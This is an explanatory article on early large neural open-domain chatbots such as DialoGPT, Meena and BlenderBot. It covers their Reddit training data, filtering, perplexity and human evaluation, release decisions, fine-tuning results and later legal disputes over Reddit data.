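# DialoGPT, Meena and the evaluation of open-domain chatbots

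## Open-domain chatbots before large-scale pre-training

An open-domain chatbot is a program that people can talk to about anything, with no fixed task to complete. Programmers have written such programs since the 1960s, but for most of that time the conversation was poor. In 2019 and 2020, three companies presented much better chatbots: Microsoft's DialoGPT, Google's Meena and Facebook's BlenderBot. All three were large neural networks trained on huge collections of exchanges from forums and other social media. Today's AI assistants are far better than these models, but improvement is still hard to measure, because an open conversation has no single right reply and no clear point at which it has succeeded.

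### Judging a conversation without a task

Many conversational programs are task-oriented, meaning that they do a specific job such as booking a ticket or finding a restaurant. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (Ni, Young and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who wants expensive Thai food in Madrid. The system searches a restaurant database and returns a name and an address. Anyone can check afterwards whether the user got what they asked for. This measure is called task success, and *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (Doğruöz and Skantze, 2022) lists it, together with efficiency, as the typical way to evaluate such systems.

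If a user says they love grilled fish, a chatbot might answer that it is a famous Chinese dish, and no database can show whether that was a good answer. One solution is to ask the user. In the Alexa Prize, a university competition that Amazon runs, people talked to a randomly chosen chatbot and then rated from one to five stars how they felt about speaking with it again. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri et al., 2018) reports that these ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5. This is a very wide spread for a five-point scale, since stars picked at random would have had a standard deviation of 1.4.

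The best-known alternative is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and has to decide whether the other party is a person. Venkatesh and colleagues rejected it for their competition, arguing that it rewards plausible but nearly empty replies and makes the judge focus on detecting a machine instead of on the conversation.

### What people had built by 2019

The oldest method is to write the replies by hand. ELIZA, published by Joseph Weizenbaum in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by putting pieces of the user's sentence into stock phrases. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, recount that people became so involved with it that they asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they typed.

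Mitsuku, Steve Worswick's chatbot, now called Kuki, works mainly on the same principle. Its rules are written in AIML, a scripting language in which an author pairs a pattern for the user's input with a reply. Wilcox and Wilcox (2011), in *Suzette, the Most Human Computer*, an account of building a rival bot, show how rigid these patterns are. In the pattern "* is good *", each asterisk stands for one or more words, so the pattern matches "raw milk is good for you" but not "life is good". Matching "I love you" anywhere in a sentence takes four rules, or twelve if other words may come between those words. This work gives the bot a consistent character, because the author has approved every line. ICONIQ, which owns the bot, says in *About Kuki’s Design and Technical Implementation* that it has millions of vetted replies after a decade of work.

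Cleverbot, which Rollo Carpenter put online in 2008, has no scripted replies. It stores what people type to it, and when a new remark resembles an old one it returns something a person once answered. Wilcox and Wilcox put its database at 45 million lines in 2011. The database grows without any programmer's help, but the user ends up talking to a patchwork of strangers. In the samples that Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, collected, Cleverbot's answer to "What is your job?" was that it worked in mental health, and its answer to "What do you do?" was that it had no job. (They call Cleverbot rule-based, which does not fit the way it works.)

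XiaoIce, which Microsoft launched in China in 2014, combined several of these methods. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how it produced replies. At each turn, a dialogue manager passed the user's message either to one of more than 230 skills, such as checking the weather or comforting the user, or to a general chat engine. The engine gathered up to 400 candidate replies from a database of past exchanges, up to 20 more from a neural network, and others from public lectures and news reports. A ranking program then chose among them. By 2018, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own earlier conversations.

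Open-domain chatbots have no set task to complete, so Zhou and colleagues measured XiaoIce by its average number of conversation turns per session, which was 23. By this measure, a skill that books a concert ticket quickly lowers the score because it shortens the session. A bot can also lengthen a session with replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", so they averaged over one to six months, reasoning that few users would return to such a bot. The measure could still miss large changes in use. When they added a module that tracks the user's mood and interests, turns per session did not change significantly, but active users on the Chinese platform Weibo rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months.

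Vinyals and Le, who worked at Google, used almost none of this machinery. They trained one neural network end to end, so it learned to reply to remarks entirely from examples, with no hand-written parts. The examples were 62 million sentences of film subtitles, and the network learned to produce each line from the one before. Subtitles do not mark who is speaking, so Vinyals and Le assumed that each line answered the last. Asked how many legs a cat has, the network produced "four, i think"; for a spider it produced "three, i think". Four people compared its answers with Cleverbot's on 200 questions. At least three of the four preferred the network on 97 questions and Cleverbot on 60, and the rest were ties or disagreements. Separate questions are a limited test of conversation, but the result was striking for a system that contained no rules about conversation.

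### How a language model works

DialoGPT, Meena and BlenderBot descend from this last approach and are described in the terms of language modelling. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the" as the next token. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text. In a chatbot, the context is the earlier turns given to the model, and the reply is the continuation.

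The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meena had 2.6 billion of them. In next-token training, the model receives real text and computes, at each position, a probability for the token that actually comes next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. This requires no human labeling, because the correct next token is already in the text.

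Vinyals and Le used a recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time and compresses everything it has received into an internal state of fixed size. The newer chatbots use the Transformer, a 2017 network design that keeps a separate representation of every token in the context. At each layer, it computes how much every other available token should contribute to each position, so a word from several turns back can directly influence the next word.

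Pre-training is the first round of training, on a large collection of text or conversations. Fine-tuning trains the same model further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as a few thousand polite conversations. A small dataset can be enough because fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained parameters.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts real text that was not in its training data. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after seeing the ones before it,

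perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. The average is 1.386, and exp(1.386) is 4. Singh (2023), in *Natural Language Processing*, writes the same quantity as the Nth root of the inverse probability of the text, which is quicker to compute by hand. The three probabilities multiply to 1/64, and the cube root of its inverse, 64, is 4.

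A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1, which a model reaches if it gives every actual token a probability of 1.

Perplexity depends on the text as well as on the model, so scores are comparable only for the same text split into the same tokens. Vinyals and Le's network reached 17 on film subtitles, where a simple model that counts five-word sequences reached 28. A smaller network of theirs reached 8 on chats from a computer helpdesk, where the simple model reached 18. Helpdesk staff repeat themselves more than film characters do, and the vocabulary was smaller, so the lower score doesn't show that the smaller network was better.

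### Incoherence and blandness

One common fault of the neural chatbots of these years was incoherence, with replies that did not fit the conversation or each other. Vinyals and Le's network answered "what is your job?" with "i'm a lawyer" and "what do you do?" with "i'm a doctor". The training explains this quite well. A single set of parameters was trained on subtitles from many different characters, and the network learned to produce each line from only the line before it. The training did not reward consistency with earlier replies. Zhou and colleagues addressed part of the problem by giving XiaoIce's network a fixed profile along with each remark. It then always gave its age as eighteen, while a network without a profile gave sixteen and then eighteen.

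The other fault was blandness. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a network on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines and listed its most probable replies to three questions: "What are you doing?", "what is your name" and "How old are you?" The top reply to all three was "I don't know." For the question about age, its average log-probability per token was −0.79, compared with −1.64 for "Twenty-five." If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.2 and 5.2.

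"I don't know" is common in films, where Li and colleagues found it in 0.45% of sentences, but its frequency only partly explains why models favor it. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) adds that dull replies are similar to one another, while interesting ones differ in many ways. If a hundred film characters were asked their age, eight might answer "I don't know" while the other ninety-two each gave a different answer. A model that had learned these proportions perfectly would still rank "I don't know" first, although nearly everyone answered the question. The specific answers were already in the network's list of candidates, but lower down, so Li and colleagues left the training unchanged and changed the ranking, penalizing replies that are probable whatever the question.

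Bland replies also make chatbots harder to evaluate. "I don't know" makes sense after almost any question, so a judge who asks only whether replies make sense will accept it. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), who introduced Meena in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, point out that entrants in Turing test contests are often vague on purpose for this reason.

### One remark, many good replies

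Much of this comes from what researchers call the one-to-many problem, in which a single remark has many good replies that may have no words in common. A person asked "What are you doing?" might say "Nothing", "I'm going home" or "Get out of here", and each would be natural in some film. Translation is much more constrained, because the original sentence determines most of what the translation must contain. Early neural chatbots took their network design and training objective from translation, and researchers also used its automatic scores to evaluate them. Venkatesh and colleagues object that these scores mainly count the words a reply shares with a human-written reference reply, and that a valid and interesting reply may share very few.

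The problem also limits how low perplexity can go. Even a perfect model of human conversation could not predict which of several good replies a person gave, so its perplexity on real conversations would stay above 1. A low perplexity shows that a model's probabilities roughly match how often people give each reply, but the one reply the program picks may still be poor.

To find out whether an automatic metric can replace human judgment, researchers can compare the two across many chatbots. Correlation measures how closely two measures rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. R² is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line fit accounts for, from 0 to 1. With only two measures, it is the square of the correlation. Adiwardana and colleagues plotted the perplexity of different versions of Meena against the scores that crowd workers (people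 paid online for small tasks) gave them in conversation. R² was 0.93, and because scores rose as perplexity fell, the correlation was about −0.96.

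## How forum threads became a chatbot

A network that learns to reply from examples needs many of them, and by 2019 online forums were the easiest place to find them. Reddit is a large American site of topic forums, called subreddits, where people post messages and reply to one another. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DIALOGPT*, trained Microsoft's chatbot on Reddit comments from 2005 to 2017. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, used Reddit comments up to July 2019 for Facebook's BlenderBot. Google's researchers described Meena's source only as "public domain social media conversations".

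### From a reply tree to training examples

Vinyals and Le used film subtitles, so they had to assume that each line answered the one before. A forum records which comment each reply answers, so a discussion forms a tree. For example, message A asks whether anyone has tried the new ramen place. B replies to A that the broth is great, and C replies to A that the place is closed on Mondays. D replies to B and asks how long the queue was.

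For DialoGPT, Zhang and colleagues treated each path from the root (the first message) to a leaf (a message with no reply) as one dialogue. The ramen thread gives two dialogues, A-B-D and A-C. For Meena, Adiwardana and colleagues instead treated every message as a response to the turns above it, up to seven. The same thread gives three pairs: B in response to A, C in response to A, and D in response to A and B. BlenderBot's examples follow Meena's pattern, with one comment as the reply and the thread above it as the context.

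To train on a dialogue, Zhang and colleagues joined its turns into one long text, x₁ to x_N, with a marker at the end. If the first m tokens are the context S and the rest are the reply T, the probability of the reply is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(T | S) = p(x_{m+1} | x₁, …, x_m) × p(x_{m+2} | x₁, …, x_{m+1}) × … × p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})

The reply "Fine, thanks" to the context "How are you?" has four tokens, counting the comma and the end marker as one each. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, then p(T | S) is their product, 0.01. Training raises this probability across all the examples, which is the same as lowering the perplexity of the replies. The perplexity of this reply is about 3.2, the fourth root of 1/0.01.

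In a longer dialogue, every turn after the first counts as a reply to what came before it. For the path A-B-D this gives

p(B, D | A) = p(B | A) × p(D | A, B)

DialoGPT's two dialogues therefore train the same three predictions as Meena's three pairs. The rules differ when B has a second reply, E. DialoGPT's rule then produces A-B-D and A-B-E, and the model trains twice on B as an answer to A, where Meena's rule would use it once, so comments with many descendants get more weight. Zhang and colleagues describe no correction for this, but Microsoft mentions a weight of 0 or 1 for each utterance in the notes it published with the code, which could provide one.

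This objective rewards the model for predicting what a forum user typed, regardless of whether the reply was good, so the choice of training comments matters a lot.

### What the filters removed

All three teams discarded a good deal of text before training. Their rules overlap, as this table shows:

| Target | DialoGPT | Meena | BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Web address in context or reply | Web address in message | Web address in comment |
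| Bots, copies, deleted text | Repetitions of at least three words in reply | "bot" in username; message repeated over 100 times; high overlap with the message it answers | Known bots; comments marked removed or deleted |
| Text other than ordinary English | Reply has none of the 50 commonest English words, or has special markers such as square brackets | Under 70% alphabetic characters | Known non-English subreddits; first character non-ASCII; over 2,048 characters with no spaces |
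| Length | Context and reply together over 200 words | Under 2 or over 128 tokens | Under 5 characters or over 128 tokens; deeper than 7 in the thread |
| Offensive text | Reply matches a blocklist; many subreddits excluded | Commercial classifier flags message | No rule |
| Bland replies | Reply consists mostly of very common three-word sequences | No separate rule | No rule |

Zhang and colleagues removed replies containing square brackets because these often belong to markup code, and replies without a single common word such as "the" or "of" because they are probably not English. The reasons for most other rules are easy to guess. The model cannot make use of a comment that depends on a link, because it cannot open the link, and a comment that copies the message above would teach the model to repeat what its user says. Adiwardana and colleagues also deleted any text that a commenter had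 quoted from the message above.

These rules are crude and remove more than intended. The common-word test would throw out "Sounds great!", and a search for "bot" in usernames also catches anyone called Abbott. Removing one message can also remove others. The Meena and BlenderBot teams dropped everything below a removed message in the tree, so a link in B would remove both B and D from the ramen thread. In DialoGPT's data, a link in D would remove the whole dialogue A-B-D.

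The rule against bland replies is the most unusual. Zhang and colleagues counted three-word sequences and removed a dialogue if 90% of the sequences in its reply had appeared more than 1,000 times. "I don't know what you mean" contains four such sequences, from "I don't know" to "what you mean", and all four are probably common enough for the reply to be removed. The rule removed only about 1% of the data, but models overuse these stock replies. Zhang and colleagues also added a ranking step against blandness, as Li and colleagues had. Meena's limit on repeated messages must have had a similar effect on the shortest stock phrases, since a bare "I don't know" surely occurs more than 100 times in a corpus of that size.

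### Size, design and training

After filtering, the three teams had very different amounts of text and trained models of very different sizes:

| | DialoGPT | Meena | BlenderBot (pre-training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 147 million dialogues | 867 million context-response pairs | 1.5 billion comments |
| Text | 1.8 billion words | 40 billion words (61 billion tokens) | 56.8 billion tokens of replies, 88.8 billion of context |
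| Parameters | 117M, 345M or 762M | 2.6B | 90M, 2.7B or 9.4B |
| Design | GPT-2, with 12 to 36 layers | Evolved Transformer, with 1 encoder block and 13 decoder blocks | Transformer; the largest has 4 encoder and 32 decoder layers |
| Training | Up to 5 passes over the data, 3 for the largest model | 30 days on 2,048 TPU cores, 164 passes | 200,000 updates for the two larger models, about 1.8 passes |

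The word counts probably exaggerate how much more training data Meena had than DialoGPT. Microsoft's release notes list 3.87 billion tokens of context and 2.14 billion tokens of replies for DialoGPT, so its reported 1.8 billion words look like a count of the replies alone.

DialoGPT uses the architecture of GPT-2, a general language model that OpenAI published in 2019. GPT-2 handles all its text as a single sequence, so DialoGPT treats the context as the beginning of a text and continues it. Zhang and colleagues trained some versions from scratch and started others from GPT-2's parameters. Meena and BlenderBot have an encoder, which processes the context, and a decoder, which uses the encoder's output to produce the reply. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, report that a more powerful decoder was the key to better conversation, which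 is why Meena's decoder is much larger than its encoder.

An automated search produced the Evolved Transformer by varying the Transformer's design and keeping the variants that predicted text better. The gain for Meena was modest. The largest Evolved Transformer that fitted in memory reached a perplexity of 10.2, and the largest ordinary Transformer reached 10.7 after the same number of training steps.

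Meena's training was very large for its time. It ran for a month on 2,048 cores of TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, and processed more than 4 million tokens a second, for a total of 10 trillion. Dividing that total by the 61 billion tokens in the dataset gives the 164 passes. But that speed counts all 256 token positions as filled in each of the 16,384 examples in a training step, and the average pair had only about 70 tokens. Either the program packed several pairs into each example, or much of the 10 trillion was padding and the true number of passes was nearer 49.

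Meena went over its training data often enough to overfit, meaning that its predictions kept improving on that text while they got worse on other text. This surprised Adiwardana and colleagues because the data contained 61 billion tokens. They countered it by switching off a random tenth of the network's internal signals during training. By contrast, Roller and colleagues' 2.7-billion-parameter model was still improving when they stopped training it, and their largest model showed no sign of overfitting after fewer than two passes over its data.

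### What forum talk teaches, and what it distorts

In forums, people respond to each other, which mostly doesn't happen in books and encyclopedias. Microsoft's project page, *DialoGPT* (2019), describes the Reddit text as less formal and more interactive than news or Wikipedia, but also noisier and "occasionally trollish".

A model trained on Reddit threads picks up facts as well as tone. Asked for the boiling point of water, DialoGPT answered "I think it's about 212 F", which is correct and sounds like a forum comment. Asked which animal has black and white stripes, it answered with a black and white striped cat. Zhang and colleagues attribute this knowledge to Reddit, though the versions that started from GPT-2 could also have learned it from GPT-2's web training text.

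The model also picks up the commenters' point of view. Because it was trained to produce the most likely comment, it claims to have possessions and opinions, as commenters do. In one sample from Microsoft's release notes, DialoGPT responds to praise for Nvidia's Titan RTX, a graphics card released after the training data ended in 2017, by saying that it has the card and loves it. Thousands of commenters in its data must have written the same about other cards. Asked who won the 2018 World Cup, it answered Germany, the reigning men's champion when the data ended.

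Forum threads are also a poor model of two people talking. In a private chat, the person who spoke first also takes the third turn, but in the path A-B-D, D may come from the person who wrote A or from someone new. None of the three teams describes marking who wrote which turn, so the model gets little training in keeping to one side of a conversation. The network trained on subtitles, which called itself a lawyer and then a doctor, had a similar problem. Roller and colleagues name group discussion as a weakness of their pre-training data, which is one reason they fine-tuned BlenderBot on conversations between pairs of crowd workers.

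The contexts are also short. Dividing the token counts by the number of examples gives DialoGPT an average context of 26 tokens and an average reply of 15. For BlenderBot the averages are 59 and 38. Meena could take in up to seven earlier turns, but these had to fit into 128 tokens, which leaves about 18 tokens for each. Adiwardana and Luong chose seven as a compromise because longer contexts take more memory. When crowd workers later chatted with Meena for 14 to 28 turns, the start of the conversation dropped out of its context well before the end.

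Offensive language survives filtering. Roller and colleagues measured this with a 90-million-parameter model trained on a less strictly filtered version of their Reddit data. They gave it the openings of real conversations and checked its replies with a list of unsafe words and a classifier trained to recognize offensive text. They ran the same checks on the replies people had written.

| Share of replies flagged | Reddit contexts, word list | Reddit contexts, classifier | Crowd workers' small talk, word list | Crowd workers' small talk, classifier |
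|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.9% | 18.5% | 0.32% | 3.8% |
| Model after pre-training on Reddit | 4.4% | 17.8% | 0.10% | 12.1% |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 0.6% | 9.5% | 0.05% | 1.6% |

On Reddit contexts, the pre-trained model used listed words about a third as often as people did, yet the classifier flagged its replies almost as often as theirs. Most of the replies it flagged therefore contained no listed word, and a blocklist like DialoGPT's would have missed them. The gap between the model and people was larger in small talk. People were polite there, and the classifier flagged 3.8% of what they wrote but 12.1% of the model's replies, so the model had kept some of this behavior from its Reddit training. The classifier also makes mistakes, so these percentages are best read as comparisons.

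Roller and colleagues argue that better filtering of the training data would not be enough, because these models tend to copy the tone of their context, so a hostile user can still provoke a hostile answer. Zhang and colleagues warn that DialoGPT may also agree with a user's unethical statement. Checking only the reply would miss this, since a reply such as "Yes, exactly" contains nothing offensive.

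### What the companies released and withheld

Microsoft published DialoGPT's parameters in all three sizes, the training code, and a script that let anyone rebuild the dataset. It held back the decoding script, which turns the model's probabilities into a reply, because the model still sometimes produced toxic replies. Microsoft offered a demonstration with toxicity controls by invitation only. Zhang and colleagues said a major motive for releasing the model was research into bias and offence.

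Withholding the script achieved little. By January 2020, about two months after the release, Microsoft's release notes listed decoders by outside programmers, and the project's web page links to one that is ten lines long. But it did complicate comparisons. When Adiwardana and colleagues tested DialoGPT against Meena, they had to write their own decoder. They also could not use the ranking step meant to reduce bland replies, because it needed a second model that Microsoft had not yet released.

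Google did not release Meena. Adiwardana and Luong wrote in January 2020 that there would be no public demonstration for now because of safety and bias challenges, and that Google might release the parameters in the coming months. In *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world*, MIT Technology Review called the caution probably wise and pointed to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist and misogynistic abuse within hours of its 2016 launch on Twitter. Even in test conversations, Google used a classifier to remove potentially toxic candidate replies, so the published transcripts don't show what Meena would have said without it.

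Google published those transcripts, but Roller and colleagues complained that it had not released the model, the fixed set of test contexts or the exact wording of the questions put to the raters, and that this made certain comparisons difficult. For BlenderBot, they published the parameters, the fine-tuning and evaluation code, and the conversation logs. In their view, human ratings depend so much on the set-up that access to the model is the most reliable way to find out what it can do.

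### Reddit data since 2020

DialoGPT and BlenderBot both relied on Pushshift, a third-party archive of Reddit comments that anyone could download. Reddit cut off outside access to its data interface in 2023, and the original archive has since disappeared, according to *Utilities for Reddit Data Science*, a guide from the Community Data Science Collective that academic researchers updated in May 2026. Microsoft's script, as written, can no longer rebuild DialoGPT's corpus because it downloads from the old address. A successor project, ArcticShift, distributes the historical archive and still collects new comments, and volunteers share monthly updates as torrents (files that users download from one another). A researcher with enough disk space could still assemble something close to the 2005–2017 data.

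Companies face more legal risk than they did in 2019 because Reddit now sells licences to its data and sues over unlicensed copying. It accuses Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of scraping its forums for training data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that a federal judge sent the case back to a California state court in March 2026. The judge held that Reddit's claims, which include breach of its user agreement and trespass on its servers, were not in substance copyright claims. The order settles only which court hears the case, but it matters for training data because fair use, which has helped AI companies in lawsuits over books, is a defence to copyright claims and not to breach of contract. In a separate case, a court has let Reddit proceed with claims that the AI search company Perplexity and the data scraper SerpApi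 wrongly took its posts from Google's search results (MediaPost, *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi*, 2026).

Reddit's licensing business has not grown as investors hoped. Its shares had their worst fall ever in the summer of 2026 after the company announced no new data deals with its quarterly results, according to *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (The Straits Times, 2026). Reddit is also closing off the pages that scrapers copy. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the company planned to start testing a login-only version of the site in the last quarter of 2026, in part to keep AI companies from scraping it.

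## What size, general pre-training and fine-tuning each contributed

DialoGPT, Meena and BlenderBot differed in size, training text and method, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Experiments that changed one thing and kept the rest the same give better evidence. In most of these, training on a small amount of well-chosen conversation helped more than a large increase in model size.

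### Starting from a general language model

Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of DialoGPT at each of its three sizes, one from scratch and one starting from GPT-2's parameters. They tested both versions on 6,000 Reddit contexts using the metrics BLEU-4 and NIST-4, which count the sequences of up to four words that a reply shares with people's replies to the same message. NIST-4 gives more weight to rarer sequences.

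| Parameters | Starting point | NIST-4 | BLEU-4 | Two-word sequences that are distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | Scratch | 1.37 | 1.77% | 15.9% |
| 117M | GPT-2 | 2.41 | 1.55% | 39.9% |
| 345M | Scratch | 3.08 | 4.59% | 25.6% |
| 345M | GPT-2 | 3.06 | 4.56% | 26.3% |
| 762M | Scratch | 3.10 | 5.19% | 29.3% |
| 762M | GPT-2 | 2.90 | 5.25% | 29.9% |

Starting from GPT-2's pre-trained weights made a clear difference only to the smallest model. Its NIST-4 score rose from 1.37 to 2.41 and its replies became much more varied, though its BLEU-4 score slipped slightly. GPT-2 had probably learned a wider range of phrases than a small model could learn from Reddit. That would help on NIST, which gives more weight to rare sequences, but do little for BLEU, which mostly counts common ones. At 345M parameters, the models trained with and without GPT-2's weights scored almost the same, so 147 million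 dialogues were apparently enough for a model of that size, at least as far as these metrics can detect.

General pre-training was less effective without the Reddit training. On a separate set of 2,208 Reddit contexts, Zhang and colleagues give results for a 345M model they call only "GPT", presumably GPT-2 without any dialogue training. Its BLEU-4 score was 1.06%, against 2.31% for DialoGPT at the same size.

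Increasing the model's size helped much more at first than later. When trained from scratch, the model gained 1.71 points of NIST-4 between 117M and 345M parameters but only 0.02 between 345M and 762M. Zhang and colleagues write that the larger model was consistently better, but in their table the versions fine-tuned from GPT-2 score somewhat lower on NIST-4 at 762M than at 345M. Human judges had no clear preference between these two sizes either. Three judges compared the replies of the 345M and 762M versions to each of 2,000 contexts, and their votes split 45% to 45% on relevance, 48% to 47% on informativeness and 47% to 47% on which reply sounded more human. With 6,000 votes on each question, the comparison would probably have detected a true gap of more than about three percentage points. But the judges rated single replies, and a larger model's advantages might show only over a longer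 conversation.

### Four small datasets

The conversations between pairs of crowd workers that Roller and colleagues used to fine-tune BlenderBot came from four datasets:

| Dataset | Utterances | What the pairs did |
|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 140,000 | Got to know each other, each playing a persona of a few sentences such as "I have a pet hamster" |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 194,000 | Discussed one of 1,250 topics in depth, with Wikipedia passages to draw on |
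| Empathetic Dialogues | 50,000 | One described an emotional situation and the other listened and responded |
| Blended Skill Talk | 76,000 | Mixed personality, knowledge and empathy in one conversation |

Together these come to 460,000 utterances, or about one for every 3,300 Reddit comments in the pre-training data.

The fourth dataset addresses a problem with the other three. *Can You Put it All Together* (Smith, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) explains that a model can learn each skill separately and still choose badly between them. ConvAI2 dialogues come with personas and Wizard of Wikipedia dialogues come with a topic, so a model trained on both may learn to talk about itself whenever the context includes a persona, whatever the other person has just said. One remedy was to add a persona and a topic to every dialogue in the three older datasets, so that neither indicated which skill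 to use.

The other remedy was to collect new conversations that mix the skills. One worker in each pair received three suggested replies at every turn, one from each of three models trained on a single skill. The worker could use a suggestion, edit it or ignore it, and took one up in 20.5% of turns. Other workers then labelled more than 700 of the conversations, and over 70% of these contained at least three of four elements: knowledge, empathy, personal background and personal situations. The personas could make the talk a little contrived, as when a worker whose persona wore cat-eye glasses said they could not play football because the glasses would break.

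Fine-tuning lowered perplexity far more than increasing the model's size did. On held-out conversations from the four datasets, fine-tuning reduced the 2.7-billion-parameter model's average from 13.71 to 8.98. Moving from 2.7 to 9.4 billion parameters without fine-tuning lowered it only to 12.95. Some of the drop from fine-tuning is unsurprising, since a model gets better at predicting the kind of text it has just trained on, so the judges' votes are better evidence.

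Roller and colleagues collected these votes by showing people two whole conversations and asking which speaker they would prefer for a long chat. For cheap preliminary tests, they used self-chat, in which one model plays both sides. The fine-tuned 2.7-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 90-million-parameter model by 57% to 43%, which was not statistically significant. With about 140 votes, a significant win would have required roughly 59%, so the test was too small to show whether a thirtyfold difference in size matters. The same kind of test showed a significant gain from fine-tuning. Giving the fine-tuned model a persona at chat time added a small gain that was not significant.

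In the final tests, judges compared conversations between models and crowd workers with conversations between two people. The 2.7-billion-parameter model won 36% of the votes with Reddit pre-training alone and 49%, close to an even split, after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned 90-million-parameter model won 42%, more than the model thirty times its size that had trained only on Reddit. This comparison is indirect, because judges did not compare the two bots with each other. The largest model, with 9.4 billion parameters, won 45%, so the extra size did not help here.

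In the 90-million-parameter model, fine-tuning also roughly halved the share of replies that the safety classifier flagged on Reddit contexts, from 17.8% to 9.5%. Roller and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the crowd workers were told not to use toxic language.

### LaMDA: size and fine-tuning side by side

Google's LaMDA (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), a successor to Meena with up to 137 billion parameters, was pre-trained on a broader mixture of text. Half of it was still dialogue from public forums, but the rest was general web pages, Wikipedia and computer code. The dataset had 1.56 trillion words, nearly forty times as many as Meena's. Google chose the mixture to make the model good at dialogue while keeping its ability to do other things, such as writing code.

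The second change was to fine-tune on people's judgements of replies, instead of only on examples of good conversation. Crowd workers talked to the model in 6,400 dialogues, and other workers marked whether each reply was sensible (it makes sense in the context), specific (it fits this context in particular) and interesting. A further 8,000 dialogues supplied labels for safety. The model learned to predict these labels, and Google used its predictions to filter 2.5 million turns from the pre-training data, keeping 800,000 as new training text. In conversation, the model generated several candidate replies. The system dropped any with a low predicted safety score and ranked the rest on the other three scores, with sensibleness counting three times as much as each of the other two.

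A last stage taught the model to check its claims with a search system, a calculator and a translator before replying. In one example, the model first wrote that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had influenced the painter Miró, who had finished his career before her first solo show. After two searches, it replaced the claim with a fact about her Japanese flower arranging.

Thoppilan and colleagues ran the whole procedure at several sizes, so LaMDA is the best single source on how size and fine-tuning combine. The table gives the percentage of replies that crowd workers judged to have each quality. "Grounded" is the percentage of replies making factual claims in which an authoritative source supports those claims.

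| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, pre-trained only | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 |
| 137B, pre-trained only | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 |
| 2B, fine-tuned | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 |
| 137B, fine-tuned | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 |

The small fine-tuned model beat the large pre-trained one on everything except groundedness. Size helps most with facts, probably because a larger model can store more of them. Size also helped more with fine-tuning than without it, since going from 2 to 137 billion parameters added 10.5 points of sensibleness to the fine-tuned model and only 3.6 to the pre-trained one. The larger model evidently had abilities that pre-training alone left unused. Thoppilan and colleagues estimate that reaching 92.3% sensibleness without fine-tuning would have taken a model several orders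 of magnitude larger.

"Fine-tuned" here includes filtering and ranking candidate replies and using a search tool. The model was also trained on the same kinds of label that the test then measured. A test of helpfulness partly avoids this overlap. Workers talked to versions of the 137-billion-parameter model that played Mount Everest or recommended music. Given a single opening line in which it introduced itself as the mountain, the pre-trained model stayed in character in 85% of its messages, but only 18% were helpful. After fine-tuning, the figures were 91% and 65%. Fine-tuning mainly made the model more helpful, since it could already play the role well after pre-training.

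### From BlenderBot 3 to general assistants

Facebook (now Meta) moved in the same direction in 2021 with BlenderBot 2, which learned from new crowd-worker dialogues to search the internet and store notes on earlier conversations. In *There is no rose without a thorn*, Lee, Shim and colleagues (2022) show how a model can pick up quirks from such data. BlenderBot 2 seldom searched on the first turn, even when a question needed it, and they trace this to training conversations that open with small talk. The workers also had no guideline on when to search.

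With BlenderBot 3, Meta stopped training its largest chatbots from scratch on conversation. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) started with OPT-175B, a general language model trained on several sources of text, of which Reddit discussions were only one. They fine-tuned it on about twenty public datasets of question answering, open-domain chat and task-oriented dialogue. One network handled every step of a reply, including deciding whether to search, writing the query, picking out the relevant passage and composing the answer.

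BlenderBot 3 was hardly an advance on the original BlenderBot at small talk. In conversations of 15 messages, crowd workers marked 88.1% of its replies as engaging, against 93.9% for the original. They marked more of its replies as knowledgeable (46.4% against 14.7%) and found fewer factual errors in them. Its final rating was 4.45 out of 5, against 4.32 for the original, but the difference was not significant. The original bot mostly avoided facts and made pleasant remarks, which was enough to keep a short chat going.

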